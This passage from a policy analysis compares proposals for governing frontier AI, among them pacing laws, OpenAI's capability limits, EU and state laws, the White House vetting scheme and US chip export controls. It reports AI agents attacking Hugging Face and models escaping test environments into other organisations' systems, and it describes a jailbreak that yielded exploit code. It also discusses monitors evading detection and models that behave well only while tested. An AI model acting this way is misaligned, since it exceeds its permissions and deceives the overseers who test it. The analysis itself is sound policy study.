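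The calculation also shows that a fixed wait delays the acceleration without stopping it. Even with a 60-day wait, the time per generation falls from 150 days to 44, and the fifth model is finished before the fourth has completed its wait. By that stage, the agency's power to lengthen the wait would matter more than the initial 60 or 90 days, and the agency would have to use that power quickly. It would also have to define "much more capable", because otherwise a company could avoid the wait by improving its models in many small steps.

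Waiting could also shrink the American lead over China. Amodei says American companies are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models. If Chinese developers kept up their pace, a delay of 75 to 105 days would use up a fifth to more than half of that lead. He accepts this loss because he expects export controls to slow China too.

### OpenAI's limits and how to measure them

Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, published a proposal on the same day as Amodei's second essay. OpenAI wants standards built on two principles. The first is a limit on how much smarter than people a superintelligence may become. This limit could rise as safety techniques improve and as people become more capable. The second is a series of capability thresholds. A developer may pass each one only after showing that its safeguards are sufficient.

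The second principle is close to Amodei's fifth. The first goes further than anything in his outline because it would apply even to an AI that shared human goals perfectly. Altman and Brockman argue that people may be unable to control something far beyond their understanding, however well it behaves. In a post quoted in NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026), Altman expects progress to depend at first on whether developers can monitor and align their models. He thinks society will soon afterwards have to decide how much smarter than people it is comfortable letting AI become.

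To place the thresholds, OpenAI favours a measure called perplexity, used alongside other tests. A language model works through a text and gives a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. Perplexity shows how well it predicted the tokens that actually came next:

perplexity = exp(−(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ) / n)

Here p₁ is the probability the model gave the first correct token, p₂ the second, and so on through a text of n tokens. A model that gives every correct token a probability of one in eight has a perplexity of 8. If it improves to one in four, its perplexity falls to 4. Lower is better, and since the measure needs no exam questions, a model can't reach a maximum score on it as it can on a test.

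People Matters' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* traces the proposal to an essay of 22 November by Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, who called for shared measures of progress. According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), Pachocki concedes that laboratories can't easily compare their perplexity scores and that perplexity misses the gains a model makes by reasoning step by step. OpenAI has published its scores over time, but it calculated them with internal code, so outsiders can't check them. A regulator would need at least a common secret text, a standard way of counting tokens and access to the models. Even then, perplexity would only rank models against one another. The first principle depends on how far a model exceeds a person at research or persuasion, which perplexity wouldn't show.

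OpenAI would base the first threshold on monitorability, which is whether people can follow what a model is doing. A developer would presumably have to show how often its monitors catch a misbehaving model, including one that tries to hide its misbehavior. OpenAI says models have become harder to monitor as they have grown more capable. If that continues, a strict test would stop progress until researchers reversed the trend, and a lenient test would change little.

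OpenAI doesn't say who would enforce these standards or what governments should do. This is a serious gap because one company can't learn what another is doing from a published standard, and OpenAI itself had complained about not knowing. Amodei's outline at least provides inspectors who could find out. He has welcomed OpenAI's metric as a step towards a common measure, so the two proposals could be combined, with an agency using perplexity as one of the measures to set its thresholds.

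### Whether the rules would favour the companies that propose them

Audits, evaluators and risk reports cost money. Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video company Argil, objects that frontier companies can afford large legal teams and would use the rules to shut out newcomers, Freedom Bunker reports. Amodei's answer is to exempt smaller companies. That would protect a start-up that builds products on existing models, but a new company trying to reach the frontier would face all the obligations just as it began to threaten the leaders. The added expense may be minor for such a company because training a frontier model already costs so much, but waiting for approval could be a significant burden.

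Le Pogam also complains that Amodei discusses aligning AI at length but never discusses aligning the officials who could block it. Amodei's second principle would give regulators considerable power over a handful of companies, and his outline leaves open how companies or the public could challenge the regulators' decisions.

Other critics point to Anthropic's market position. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees that commercial competition worsens the dangers and that regulation can change what companies do. But he noted in September that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares, and he didn't want such a company to set the pace for everyone. Amodei later called for binding law, which partly addresses this objection because an agency would set the thresholds.

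David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, accused Anthropic in 2025 of regulatory capture, in which a company shapes the rules to suit itself. According to UA.News, the economist Alex Tabarrok replies that real regulatory capture takes years and happens mostly in private, while the argument over AI is taking place in public, before voters who distrust the industry. His reply fits Amodei's essays better than Anthropic's lobbying. In October a draft bill that the company had been promoting in Congress leaked, and one of the company's leading lobbyists then promised to revise it. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) reports that the draft would have overridden some state laws and limited the government's power to block dangerous models to cases of imminent catastrophic harm. The November essay asks for nearly the opposite on both points.

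Charlie Bullock of the policy group LawAI agrees with many of the essay's proposals but thinks Anthropic will keep resisting strong laws. As a test, he suggests that someone write the bill Amodei describes and that Anthropic then say publicly whether it supports it. Amodei has promised to make passing as much of his outline as possible one of his top priorities. Until such a bill exists, Anthropic's lobbying is better evidence of what the company wants than its chief executive's essays are. Whether the rules are good doesn't depend on Anthropic's motives, however. A waiting period that binds every American developer would slow Anthropic as well, even if the company gained from slowing the others.

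### Whether pacing is too weak

A slowdown can also lose some of its effect if smaller-scale research continues. Amodei admits that the smaller experiments Anthropic still runs will make up for some of the time lost to its delay, though not nearly all of it. Researchers often find better methods in small experiments and apply them later at full scale, so a delayed run may produce a stronger model than the original one would have. The proposed law would have the same weakness, because it regulates frontier models and leaves most research alone. Fixing this would require something like the ban MIRI proposes on research into better training methods. Advocates of pacing accept a less effective slowdown to avoid such a ban.

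The exemption for safety work could also allow gains in capability. A technique that makes a model follow instructions more reliably also makes it more useful, so a new model that spends its 60 days improving such techniques may still advance the next generation. Evaluators inside the company could question doubtful projects, but they would need a clearer definition of safety work than Amodei has offered so far.

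Andrew Yoon of the non-profit CivAI thinks the proposed waits are too short. He told TechCrunch that nothing in the outline would stop AI progress "from dramatically accelerating from where it is today". The worked example supports him if the wait stays fixed at 60 or 90 days. Amodei can reply that the agency may extend the wait and that the fifth principle would let it block a model. Whether the law slowed AI progress would then depend on the agency's judgement and on how much political pressure it could withstand.

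Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project doubt that any agency could make that judgement. Like Scher, they argue that nobody can reliably foresee a model's dangers, so approving models case by case would let companies continue acting dangerously with official approval. This is a strong objection to capability thresholds, and it applies equally to OpenAI's proposal and Amodei's. It is weaker against the waiting period, because an agency needs to know only that a new model is much more capable than the last one, not how dangerous it could be.

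Some politicians conclude that only a ban would be enough. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September. The bill would permanently outlaw AI that surpasses human intellectual abilities and pause the development of advanced AI until Congress passes comprehensive rules.

Amodei calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable" for three reasons: authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, AI will bring great benefits, and he believes developers can make it safe. Mowshowitz replies that the first reason applies only to a pause that China doesn't join, and asks whether Amodei would want one that included everyone. He also says Amodei doesn't explain why he thinks safe development is possible or how Anthropic would notice if it weren't. Amodei promises to stop if he comes to believe that AI can't be developed safely,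 but he hasn't named a finding that would change his mind. A law could state in advance which test results would require a company to stop.

Even sympathetic observers doubt that anyone has worked out how to set the pace. Mowshowitz reports in *Being Against Handoverism* that the computer scientist Boaz Barak thinks keeping humans in control requires a cap on the rate of progress, but knows no good way to set or enforce one. Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, prefers pacing to a pause because he thinks a pause could leave the world in a worse position when development resumes. But he complains that no one knows what pacing means in practice, which lets supporters promise benefits it won't bring and opponents attack plans nobody holds. He wrote this twelve days before Amodei's second essay, which specifies a mechanism and a number of days but leaves the capability thresholds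 blank. Leicht expects governments to try pacing soon anyway, probably after further incidents, and fears they will adopt a flawed version if nobody has prepared a better one.

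## The case for supervising developers without a cap

Supporters of supervision want outsiders to inspect and test frontier models, courts to hold developers liable for harm, and governments to intervene against particular dangers, such as a model that helps people carry out cyberattacks. They would not cap how capable models can be or require a minimum wait between them.

Supervision without a cap comes from industries such as banking, where outside auditors test a firm's controls without limiting how large it may grow. National Law Review's *Trump’s AI Accord* applies the idea to AI, arguing that managers shouldn't be the only judges of their own safeguards and that a detailed rulebook would soon be out of date. Supporters can add that a cap would block capable models whose faults the developer could have fixed. The European Union requires a version of this supervision by law, while the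 Trump administration, which opposes most AI regulation, accepts a voluntary one.

### What the laws require

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk once its training has used more than 10²⁵ FLOP. That is ten times the level at which MIRI's treaty would prohibit training, but the Act lets developers exceed it if they take on extra duties. They have to notify the European Commission within two weeks, test the model, reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and protect the weights against theft.

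The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents and, if those are insufficient, evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, with access to the source code if necessary. Under Article 93, it can also require a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so a company with sales of €50 billion could be fined up to €1.5 billion.

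California's SB 53 relies on disclosure. It covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP, and the heaviest duties fall on developers with over $500 million in annual revenue. These companies must write, publish and follow their own safety frameworks. The attorney general can sue a company that breaks its own framework or lies about its risks, but SB 53 gives no official the power to block a model. New York's RAISE Act is similar, but it sets a shorter deadline for reporting incidents and creates a new office to oversee developers.

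China checks AI services before the public can use them. Under rules in force since August 2023, a company whose chatbot could influence public opinion must carry out a security assessment and file details of its algorithms with the Cyberspace Administration. Since September 2025, providers have also had to label AI-generated content, visibly and in the file's metadata. Much of this concerns what a model says, including whether it upholds "core socialist values", and has little to do with loss of control. But regulators could use the same process to test for other dangers, and they already have the power to suspend a service.

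| Law | Main duties of a frontier developer | Who checks | Sanction |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Test for systemic risks and reduce them, report serious incidents, secure the weights | European Commission, through its AI Office | Fine of up to 3% of turnover or €15 million; restriction or recall of the model |
| California SB 53 | Publish and follow a safety framework, report on each new model, report critical incidents within 15 days | Office of Emergency Services receives the incident reports; attorney general enforces | Up to $1 million per violation |
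| New York RAISE Act, from 1 January 2027 | Publish a safety framework, report incidents within 72 hours | Office within the Department of Financial Services; attorney general enforces | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million for repeat violations |
| China's generative AI and labelling rules | Assess security, file algorithms, label AI-generated content | Cyberspace Administration of China | Warning, order to correct, suspension of the service |

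Liability works without an inspector, because a company that has to pay for the harm its model causes has a reason to look for faults that no regulator thought of. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive treats software as a product, so people injured by defective AI that goes on sale after 9 December 2026 won't have to prove that its maker was careless.

California's SB 813, as Senator Jerry McNerney introduced it in 2025, would have combined liability with inspection. The state would license private bodies to certify developers, and certified developers would gain some protection against lawsuits, which would reward them for submitting to checks. But the certifiers would compete for customers, and developers might choose lenient ones. Liability also deters less as the possible damage grows, because a company can't pay out more than it owns, and nobody could sue after a catastrophe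 on the scale that MIRI fears.

### The White House plan to vet models

The federal government has its own voluntary testing scheme. Trump created it on 2 June 2026 with an executive order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). The order directs agencies to build a classified test of AI models' cyber capabilities. The director of the National Security Agency then decides which models are powerful enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers of these models can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners, and can work with officials to choose those partners.

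An earlier draft set the period at 90 days, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*. The signed order states that nothing in its section on model releases authorises a compulsory licence. Still, Mondaq's *New Executive Order Sets Voluntary Framework For AI Oversight And Cybersecurity* suggests that taking part may become nearly compulsory, since a company that refuses risks its reputation and invites national security scrutiny.

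That informal pressure worries critics. Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, warned that officials could use the scheme against companies in conflict with the administration. He had a recent example in the Pentagon's decision earlier in the year to label Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused to let the Pentagon use its models for surveillance or autonomous warfare.

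Outsiders can't judge how the scheme treats anyone, because the government hasn't published the rules. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) reports that officials finalised the framework in August and presented it to leading companies at the White House, but kept the text private, which annoyed smaller developers. It was still secret on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). There is good reason to hide the test questions, since developers could otherwise train their models to answer them, but that doesn't explain why the procedure should be secret too.

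The scheme is also narrow. The order directs agencies to measure cyber capabilities and doesn't mention biological weapons or models that evade human control, so a model could pose either danger and never qualify for review.

### The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Ten days after Trump signed the order, his administration used a different law to take two models off the market. Anthropic had released the models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, on 9 June. Both are built on the same underlying model. Fable was on general sale, with safeguards that block help with hacking. Mythos has fewer safeguards, and a small group of partners used it to find weaknesses in their own defences. Researchers at Amazon then found a way to make Fable identify software vulnerabilities despite its safeguards. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that in one case Fable also wrote code showing how to exploit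 the flaw. Amazon's security team alerted the White House, according to InfoQ (2026).

On 12 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic a letter requiring a licence before any foreign national could use either model. The order applied inside the United States as well as abroad, even to Anthropic's foreign employees. The company couldn't check its users' nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone, including Americans. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says that the letter gave no details of the security concern.

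Lutnick relied on two powers. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department impose interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. Under a separate regulation, the department can tell a company that it needs a licence if there is an unacceptable risk that its product will reach the military intelligence services of countries such as China or Russia.

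Mondaq's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models* explains that both claims stretched existing practice. Washington had previously tried to control model weights, but never a model itself. In opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, the department had advised that letting foreigners use software over the internet is not an export if they never receive the technology or source code. Congress was considering a bill to give the department authority over remote access, which suggests that many legislators thought the department had none. The regulation on military intelligence concerns particular countries, but the letter covered all foreigners. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order.

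On 26 June the government let more than 100 American companies and federal agencies use Mythos again, as Bove (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*. It lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and Fable returned the next day, 19 days after the letter. By then Anthropic had trained a new filter, which it says blocks Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases but also blocks harmless programming requests more often. Anthropic had also promised the government early access to future models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security. Lutnick said the department had reassessed the risk that the models would fall into the wrong hands, according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. He didn't concede that the department had lacked the authority to impose the controls,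 so it could try to impose them again.

It is hard to say whether the danger justified the order, because most of the detailed evidence comes from Anthropic and the government has published no analysis that would let outsiders check it. Anthropic reports that several weaker models found the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tested, including its small Haiku 4.5, could produce the same exploit code. If that is right, the government withdrew a product used by hundreds of millions of people over something that competitors' products could also do.

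Anthropic concluded that governments and companies need a shared way to grade such findings. Its proposed scale rates jailbreaks (techniques that get around a model's safeguards) on four criteria: how much the technique adds to what existing tools can do, how many kinds of attack it enables, how easily someone could turn it into a real attack, and how easily people could find it. Amazon's technique would score low on the first criterion if Anthropic's tests are accurate. A company that sells the models shouldn't define the scale alone, but a regulator without any scale would have to improvise, as Lutnick did.

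The episode also shows that Washington can already stop a release within hours. But its power to do so depends on who is using a model, which often makes no difference to the danger. A company that could verify nationality might have kept serving Americans, and Anthropic's American staff could have kept using both models internally. Anthropic wants a statutory power to block unsafe releases, through a process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), OpenAI also wants fixed rules for reviewing new models rather than case-by-case decisions.

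### The White House Accord

On 29 September, Trump took a milder approach, signing the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. The administration now uses "super intelligence" to mean AI in general, so the Accord covers today's frontier models.

Each company promises four layers of checks. It will monitor its models during training and deployment for dangers such as cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, and unintended hacking. An internal team will make sure the monitoring works, and an outside auditor or evaluator will assess it independently. An independent committee of the board will receive the reports and make sure the company fixes any problems.

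Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the Accord neither names the auditors nor prescribes a testing method. On 3 December the administration's AI task force and the companies agreed on deadlines, which CNA (2026) lists. By 31 December each company is to form its internal team, hire its auditor and announce how it will put its controls in place. By 31 January 2027 the companies are to have minimum internal standards, and they "will aim" to have held a board committee meeting on compliance. This order is odd, since the auditors will start work a month before the companies must have standards to be audited against.

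The Accord sets no penalty for a company that misses a deadline, such as a fine or the loss of a licence, and it puts no agency in charge of compliance. Trump called it "morally binding". A company might still suffer embarrassment or lose customers, and one that falsely claimed to have passed an audit could be sued for deception. The administration could also retaliate, as Anthropic's experience with the Pentagon suggests, but that would depend on the president's goodwill towards the company rather than on how badly it had failed.

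Even so, the Accord could matter if the auditors are competent and publish what they find. A bank's auditor works to common standards and answers to a regulator for bad work. The Accord's auditors will depend on the companies that hire them, and nobody has said what they must disclose.

### A standards body and a federal law

*Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?* (Siegler, 2026) describes a possible remedy that Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, proposed in July and other AI leaders have endorsed. A standards body would test frontier models across the industry. Applying the same tests to everyone would make results comparable and stop companies from choosing a lenient auditor. The body could also develop expertise that a government agency might struggle to hire. Its value would depend on whether developers could refuse a test or release a model that had failed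 one. Without a legal duty to submit to testing, it would have the same weakness as the Accord.

Congress could create that duty, and the Accord acknowledges that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations". But the administration wants Congress to override state AI laws without creating a new regulator, according to AGORA's summary of the *White House National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026). A bipartisan draft from June would also have temporarily suspended some state laws in return for a federal framework, according to the law firm Pillsbury.

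Even after the elections of November 2026, a new bill still needs Trump's signature or a two-thirds majority in both chambers, and bills that the old Congress doesn't pass lapse when the new one meets in January. Trump has said that AI companies should police themselves. A law that made the Accord's audits mandatory and overrode state laws in exchange therefore looks more likely than one that let the government block models. That exchange could leave the public less protected than it is now if the federal duties were weaker than those in California and New York.

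A forthcoming report on the risks and opportunities of AI may show whether the administration is changing its position. The Super Intelligence Force, a group of senior officials that Trump announced on 4 October, has 120 days to deliver it, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). The report is therefore due around the start of February 2027.

### Dangers before release

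Most of these checks happen just before a model's public release or after it. The EU's Act exempts research and testing before a model reaches the market, though its duties for the riskiest models can begin earlier. China's rules don't cover models that the public can't use, and the White House scheme counts its 30 days back from a planned release. By the time a model is close to release, spies may have stolen its weights, the company may be using it to build its successor, or it may have broken into other systems during a test.

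The last of these happened in July, when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* reports four more cases, in which Anthropic's models escaped test environments and entered other organisations' systems without permission. Meta has also disclosed an incident. A review in the last month before release does little to prevent such accidents.

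Supporters of supervision can answer that inspection need not wait for a model's release. SB 53 already requires large developers to send California regular summaries of the catastrophic risks from their internal use of models. The Accord's monitoring is supposed to run during training, and the embedded evaluators that Amodei wants would be on site throughout. Companies also save intermediate versions of a model during training, so inspectors could test those before the final model is ready.

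This is a good answer on timing, but governments have put little of it into practice. California receives summaries that the companies write themselves, and the rest is voluntary. An inspector who finds something alarming during training also needs the power to stop the run, and no American law clearly grants that power.

Earlier inspection doesn't resolve the deeper disagreement about who has to prove what. Under supervision, a developer may continue until someone finds a specific fault, whereas under OpenAI's proposed thresholds it would first have to show that its safeguards are sufficient. The difference is small for dangers that tests measure well, such as hacking, where an evaluator can count how many tasks a model completes. It is large for a model that recognises a test and behaves well until the test is over, because the inspector would find no fault and the developer would continue.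 A supervisor could treat an inconclusive test as a reason to stop, but developers would then have to wait whenever testing fell behind their models, which is most of what advocates of pacing want.

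## The case for keeping the lead

People who prioritize keeping the American lead object to laws that slow or supervise AI developers mainly because those laws don't bind Chinese developers. They argue that if superintelligence would let the first state to build it dominate all the others, people everywhere are safer if that state is a democracy. A country far ahead can also stop to fix a dangerous model and still build superintelligence first. And a rival that can't catch up has a reason to accept limits it would refuse if it expected to win.

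Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, gave the argument its best-known form in his 2024 essay *Situational Awareness*. He thought it plausible that by 2027 AI could do the work of AI researchers and then make years of progress in months. The United States would have time for alignment research during those months if it led by two years, but almost none if it led by two months. He wanted the country to be ready to use part of its lead to work on safety. Once the lead was clear, the US government could offer China a share of the benefits in return for giving up the race. He also warned that American laboratories guarded their secrets so badly that China might catch up by stealing them.

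### A lead to spend or a lead to keep

Amodei wants a lead for the same purpose, since his waiting periods would use up part of it. However, the lead allows caution only if all the American developers slow down together, so he asks for a pacing law as well as export controls. Without the law, the controls would just give American companies more room to race one another.

The Trump administration wants the lead and rejects the slowdown. In September, the president told a Los Angeles audience by phone that AI would not take over the world and that "the whole thing is a hoax", according to Financial Express' *'China has no guardrails'*. He sounded more flexible in November, after the Democrats won the midterm elections. He told CBS "I don't mind guardrails", but opposed any regulation that would put the United States in "a deep second position" behind China, The Indian Express' *US President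 Donald Trump says AI risks can be managed* reports. He didn't say which guardrails he would accept.

Trump added that China has none, but its compulsory security assessments for public chatbots are stricter than anything in American federal law. China has no cap on capability, but neither does the United States.

Trump and Amodei mainly disagree about what the danger is. Trump calls the risks manageable, so he sees no use for the extra time a lead would provide. Slowing down would waste an advantage if he is right. But if the risks are not manageable, the United States will reach the dangerous systems first, and its lead over China won't protect it from its own models.

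Jensen Huang, the chief executive of Nvidia, would instead try to stay ahead by selling China chips, within limits set by national security, so that its developers come to depend on American technology and Chinese chipmakers have to compete for customers at home. Amodei answered in January that "We cannot get the Chinese ‘addicted’ to American chips". He argued that China will build its own chip industry anyway and that sales only help it until then. The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang has argued chip sales to China will help the US* (2026) covers both arguments and notes Nvidia's financial interest in the Chinese market.

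### How the chip controls work

The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) introduced the current export controls on advanced AI chips, supercomputers and chipmaking equipment on 7 October 2022. The first version restricted chips by both arithmetic speed and network bandwidth, the rate at which a chip exchanges data with other chips. Nvidia cut the bandwidth and sold China the A800 and H800, which did arithmetic about as fast as the restricted originals, until BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) tightened the limits. Nvidia's next chip for China, the H20, had about 15% of the arithmetic power of an H200 but plenty of memory bandwidth, which made it good at running trained models. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* puts the number of H20s sold to Chinese customers before sales ended in April 2025 at about 1.5 million.

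In December 2025 Trump loosened the controls to allow sales of the H200 to China in exchange for 25% of the revenue. The January 2026 rule in the Federal Register limits shipments of a chip to China to half the volume shipped to American users, and requires buyers to screen anyone who uses the chips remotely. By the end of May the administration had approved nearly 900,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese companies, including some that the Pentagon lists as military-backed, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia lawyer says Chinese tech giants gave US government feedback* (2026). If all of them had been H200s, which match the H100 in arithmetic, they would have provided about as much computing power as everything Huawei makes in 2026. Many of the chips may never have arrived, because Beijing restricted purchases and Nvidia stopped shipping H200s to China in November.

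The controls on equipment are harder to get around. Chipmakers print circuits with lithography machines, and China can't buy the most advanced ones. Its leading chipmaker, SMIC, has to expose each layer several times on older machines, which is slower and ruins more chips. SMIC's best process fits 113 million transistors into a square millimetre, against 224 million for the TSMC process behind Nvidia's newest chips, according to Epoch AI (2026), which doesn't expect Chinese machines to close this gap before 2030. China is also short of high-bandwidth memory, stacks of memory chips that sit beside the processor and feed it data fast enough to keep it busy. Chinese makers have only begun to mass-produce it.

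Smugglers supply some of the chips that Chinese companies can't buy. An April estimate in Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* puts the smuggled total through 2025 at 660,000 H100-equivalents, with a range from 290,000 to 1.6 million. Malaysia is one likely route, according to customs records. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. *‘Troubling and potentially telling’* (Gioino, 2026) reports that on 1 December Huang conceded to Congress that some Nvidia chips had ended up in China, though he maintains that the company didn't know.

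### The rule of 16 November

Until recently, a Chinese company could also rent chips it wasn't allowed to buy. Data centres in Malaysia, Singapore and their neighbours bought the chips from Nvidia and sold Chinese customers time on them. On 16 November 2026, BIS released a rule against this that took effect three days later.

Exporters now need a licence to supply chips to a data centre anywhere outside the United States if they know it provides Chinese companies with computing power above a set limit. The limit is 12 million in "total processing performance" (TPP), which multiplies a chip's speed by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 scores 15,832, so the rule applies from 758 H100s upwards, according to The National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026). Data centres that share work count as one. The exporter must find out who the data centre's customers are and who owns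 them, and if the data centre won't say, BIS presumes that the exporter knew. Data centres that already serve Chinese companies above the limit have until mid-February 2027, 90 days from the rule's start, to get a licence.

The limit still allows useful work. At 40% of peak speed, 757 H100s would take about four months to do the 3 × 10²⁴ operations used to train DeepSeek-V3. A Chinese developer could therefore repeat that training run abroad without reaching the limit, though it couldn't train a current frontier model this way. An older BIS rule would require a licence if the developer were the data centre's main customer.

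A separate part of the rule requires a licence for any advanced AI chip sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where the US government sees a high risk of diversion. Companies headquartered in the United States are exempt if they file monthly reports. According to the National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), this exemption applies only to the five-country licence, so an American cloud company in Malaysia still needs permission to rent large amounts of computing power to a Chinese customer. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) lists a further licence requirement for the United Arab Emirates, with an exception for preapproved companies.

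The largest gap is domestic. The rule covers only exports, so its text doesn't stop a Chinese company from renting computing power inside the United States. It also repeals a Biden-era control on exporting the weights of advanced models, which the administration had already declined to enforce. Aschenbrenner feared that China would copy the product without needing the chips, and these rules do little to prevent that.

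### How far the controls have held China back

ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology, estimated China's available computing power by adding up every source, mostly up to the end of 2025.

| Source | Estimate in H100-equivalents | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Bought legally from foreign makers | 460,000 | 395,000 to 570,000 |
| Smuggled | 452,000 | 193,500 to 1,345,000 |
| Made by Chinese companies | 904,000 | 560,000 to 1,100,000 |
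| Rented abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000 to 1,800,000 |
| Total | about 2.8 million | 1.8 to 4.8 million |

The total is about an eighth of the world's supply. A second ChinaTalk estimate started from the workloads of Chinese AI companies instead of the chips and reached almost the same number, though its author warns that both could be wrong in ways that cancel out. The figures for smuggling and renting are especially uncertain. News of one alleged plot to sell $2.6 billion of Nvidia chips to China raised the median estimate for chips smuggled in 2025 from 240,000 to 312,000.

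Even so, the table shows that the controls leak but still matter. About two thirds of China's computing power comes from chips that foreign companies designed, despite four years of restrictions. Renting is the largest source, so the November rule could do more than any earlier measure if BIS can enforce it. But Chinese companies would not smuggle chips or rent them abroad if they had good ones at home.

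Production figures support the same conclusion. Epoch AI expects Huawei to make 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, worth 880,000 H100-equivalents, which is less than 4% of the 23 million it expects Nvidia to ship. With only Chinese memory, Huawei's output could stay near 1% of Nvidia's through 2028. Even if Huawei smuggled in ten times as much memory as Chinese factories supply, it would reach only about 11% that year. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* put Huawei's output at about 4% of Nvidia's for 2026, using production assumptions it called very aggressive.

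Nvidia would probably lead even without controls, so these figures don't measure the effect of the controls alone. Huawei's chips provide better evidence. A teardown of its best 2025 model found processors from TSMC in Taiwan and memory from South Korea. As its stocks of these parts run out, Huawei has moved to Chinese suppliers and shrunk each processor die from about 665 to 400 square millimetres, probably to limit defects. It also plans to use slower memory in half of its 2026 production. A company with free access to foreign suppliers would have had little reason to make these compromises.

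Huang has put the Chinese AI market at $50 billion. If Nvidia had been allowed to sell freely in China, that money could have bought 1.25 million of its B300 chips at roughly $40,000 each. Those chips would amount to more than 4 million H100-equivalents, which is more than ChinaTalk estimates China has in total. This is an upper limit, since some of the money would have gone to other equipment and to Chinese chipmakers, but half as many chips would still have raised China's total by three quarters.

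Chinese chipmakers have also gained from the restrictions. They delivered 1.65 million AI chips as Nvidia's share of the Chinese market fell below 60%, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia market share in China falls to less than 60 percent*. Tom's Hardware's *China's homegrown silicon suppliers gain traction as Nvidia struggles* describes them as real competition for running models rather than training them. An older comparison in Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* found that the speed gap between the best Chinese and Western chips had narrowed from tenfold in 2018 to threefold. Epoch AI's newer figures, which are based on lower-precision arithmetic that favours recent Nvidia chips, show a nearly sevenfold gap that could reach 17.5-fold next year.

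The Business Times' *Nvidia’s scandal gives US Congress the mandate to lock in export controls* calls the protected home market the strongest argument against the controls. Huawei can use it to build scale and improve its chips, and the revenue will help over time. For now, though, a shortage of memory and good machines limits Huawei, and more customers wouldn't supply either. Beijing's decision to restrict H200 purchases also supports Amodei's view that China doesn't intend to become dependent.

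Better algorithms weaken chip controls, and customs enforcement can't prevent this. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed for a given capability falls to a third each year. At that rate, a developer with an eighth of the computing power could match a given model just under two years later without any more chips. Distillation can shorten the delay, and Chinese models do trail by less than two years. Chip controls can therefore postpone a Chinese model that helps people build weapons, but they can't prevent one. A delay is enough for someone who wants a lead in order to slow down, as long as American developers use the time to do so, but anyone who wants permanent superiority has to keep tightening the controls and keep moving ahead.

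### The view from Beijing

Chinese officials describe the controls as an attempt to suppress a competitor. Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* reports that the Commerce Ministry responded to the November rule by accusing Washington of stretching the idea of national security and departing from what the two presidents had agreed. A Foreign Ministry spokesman called the rule "economic coercion and long-arm jurisdiction" (Rediff's *Ahead of Trump visit, China slams US curbs on chips*). In May 2025 the Commerce Ministry had already argued that American guidance against using Huawei's chips anywhere in the world denied other countries their right to develop advanced chips and AI (SHINE's *China calls US attempt to ban Chinese chips 'unilateral bullying and protectionism'*).

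China can retaliate by restricting exports of rare earths and other minerals that American industry needs, and it can also be less willing to talk about safety. BIS published its rule three days before Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, and The Straits Times' *China warns US of retaliation over new AI chip restrictions* suggested that the dispute could affect the two governments' first dialogue on AI safety.

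The damage to trust could outlast one meeting. For any agreement to limit AI, China would have to accept that the limits exist for safety, and years of controls meant to keep it behind make that harder to believe. A cap on training would look like a way to keep China in second place. The November rule adds to the problem because BIS also announced that its 2023 rule had always forbidden exports to foreign data centres whose main user was Chinese, and invited companies that had understood it differently to report themselves. This will make it harder for the US to convince China that it won't reinterpret a treaty.

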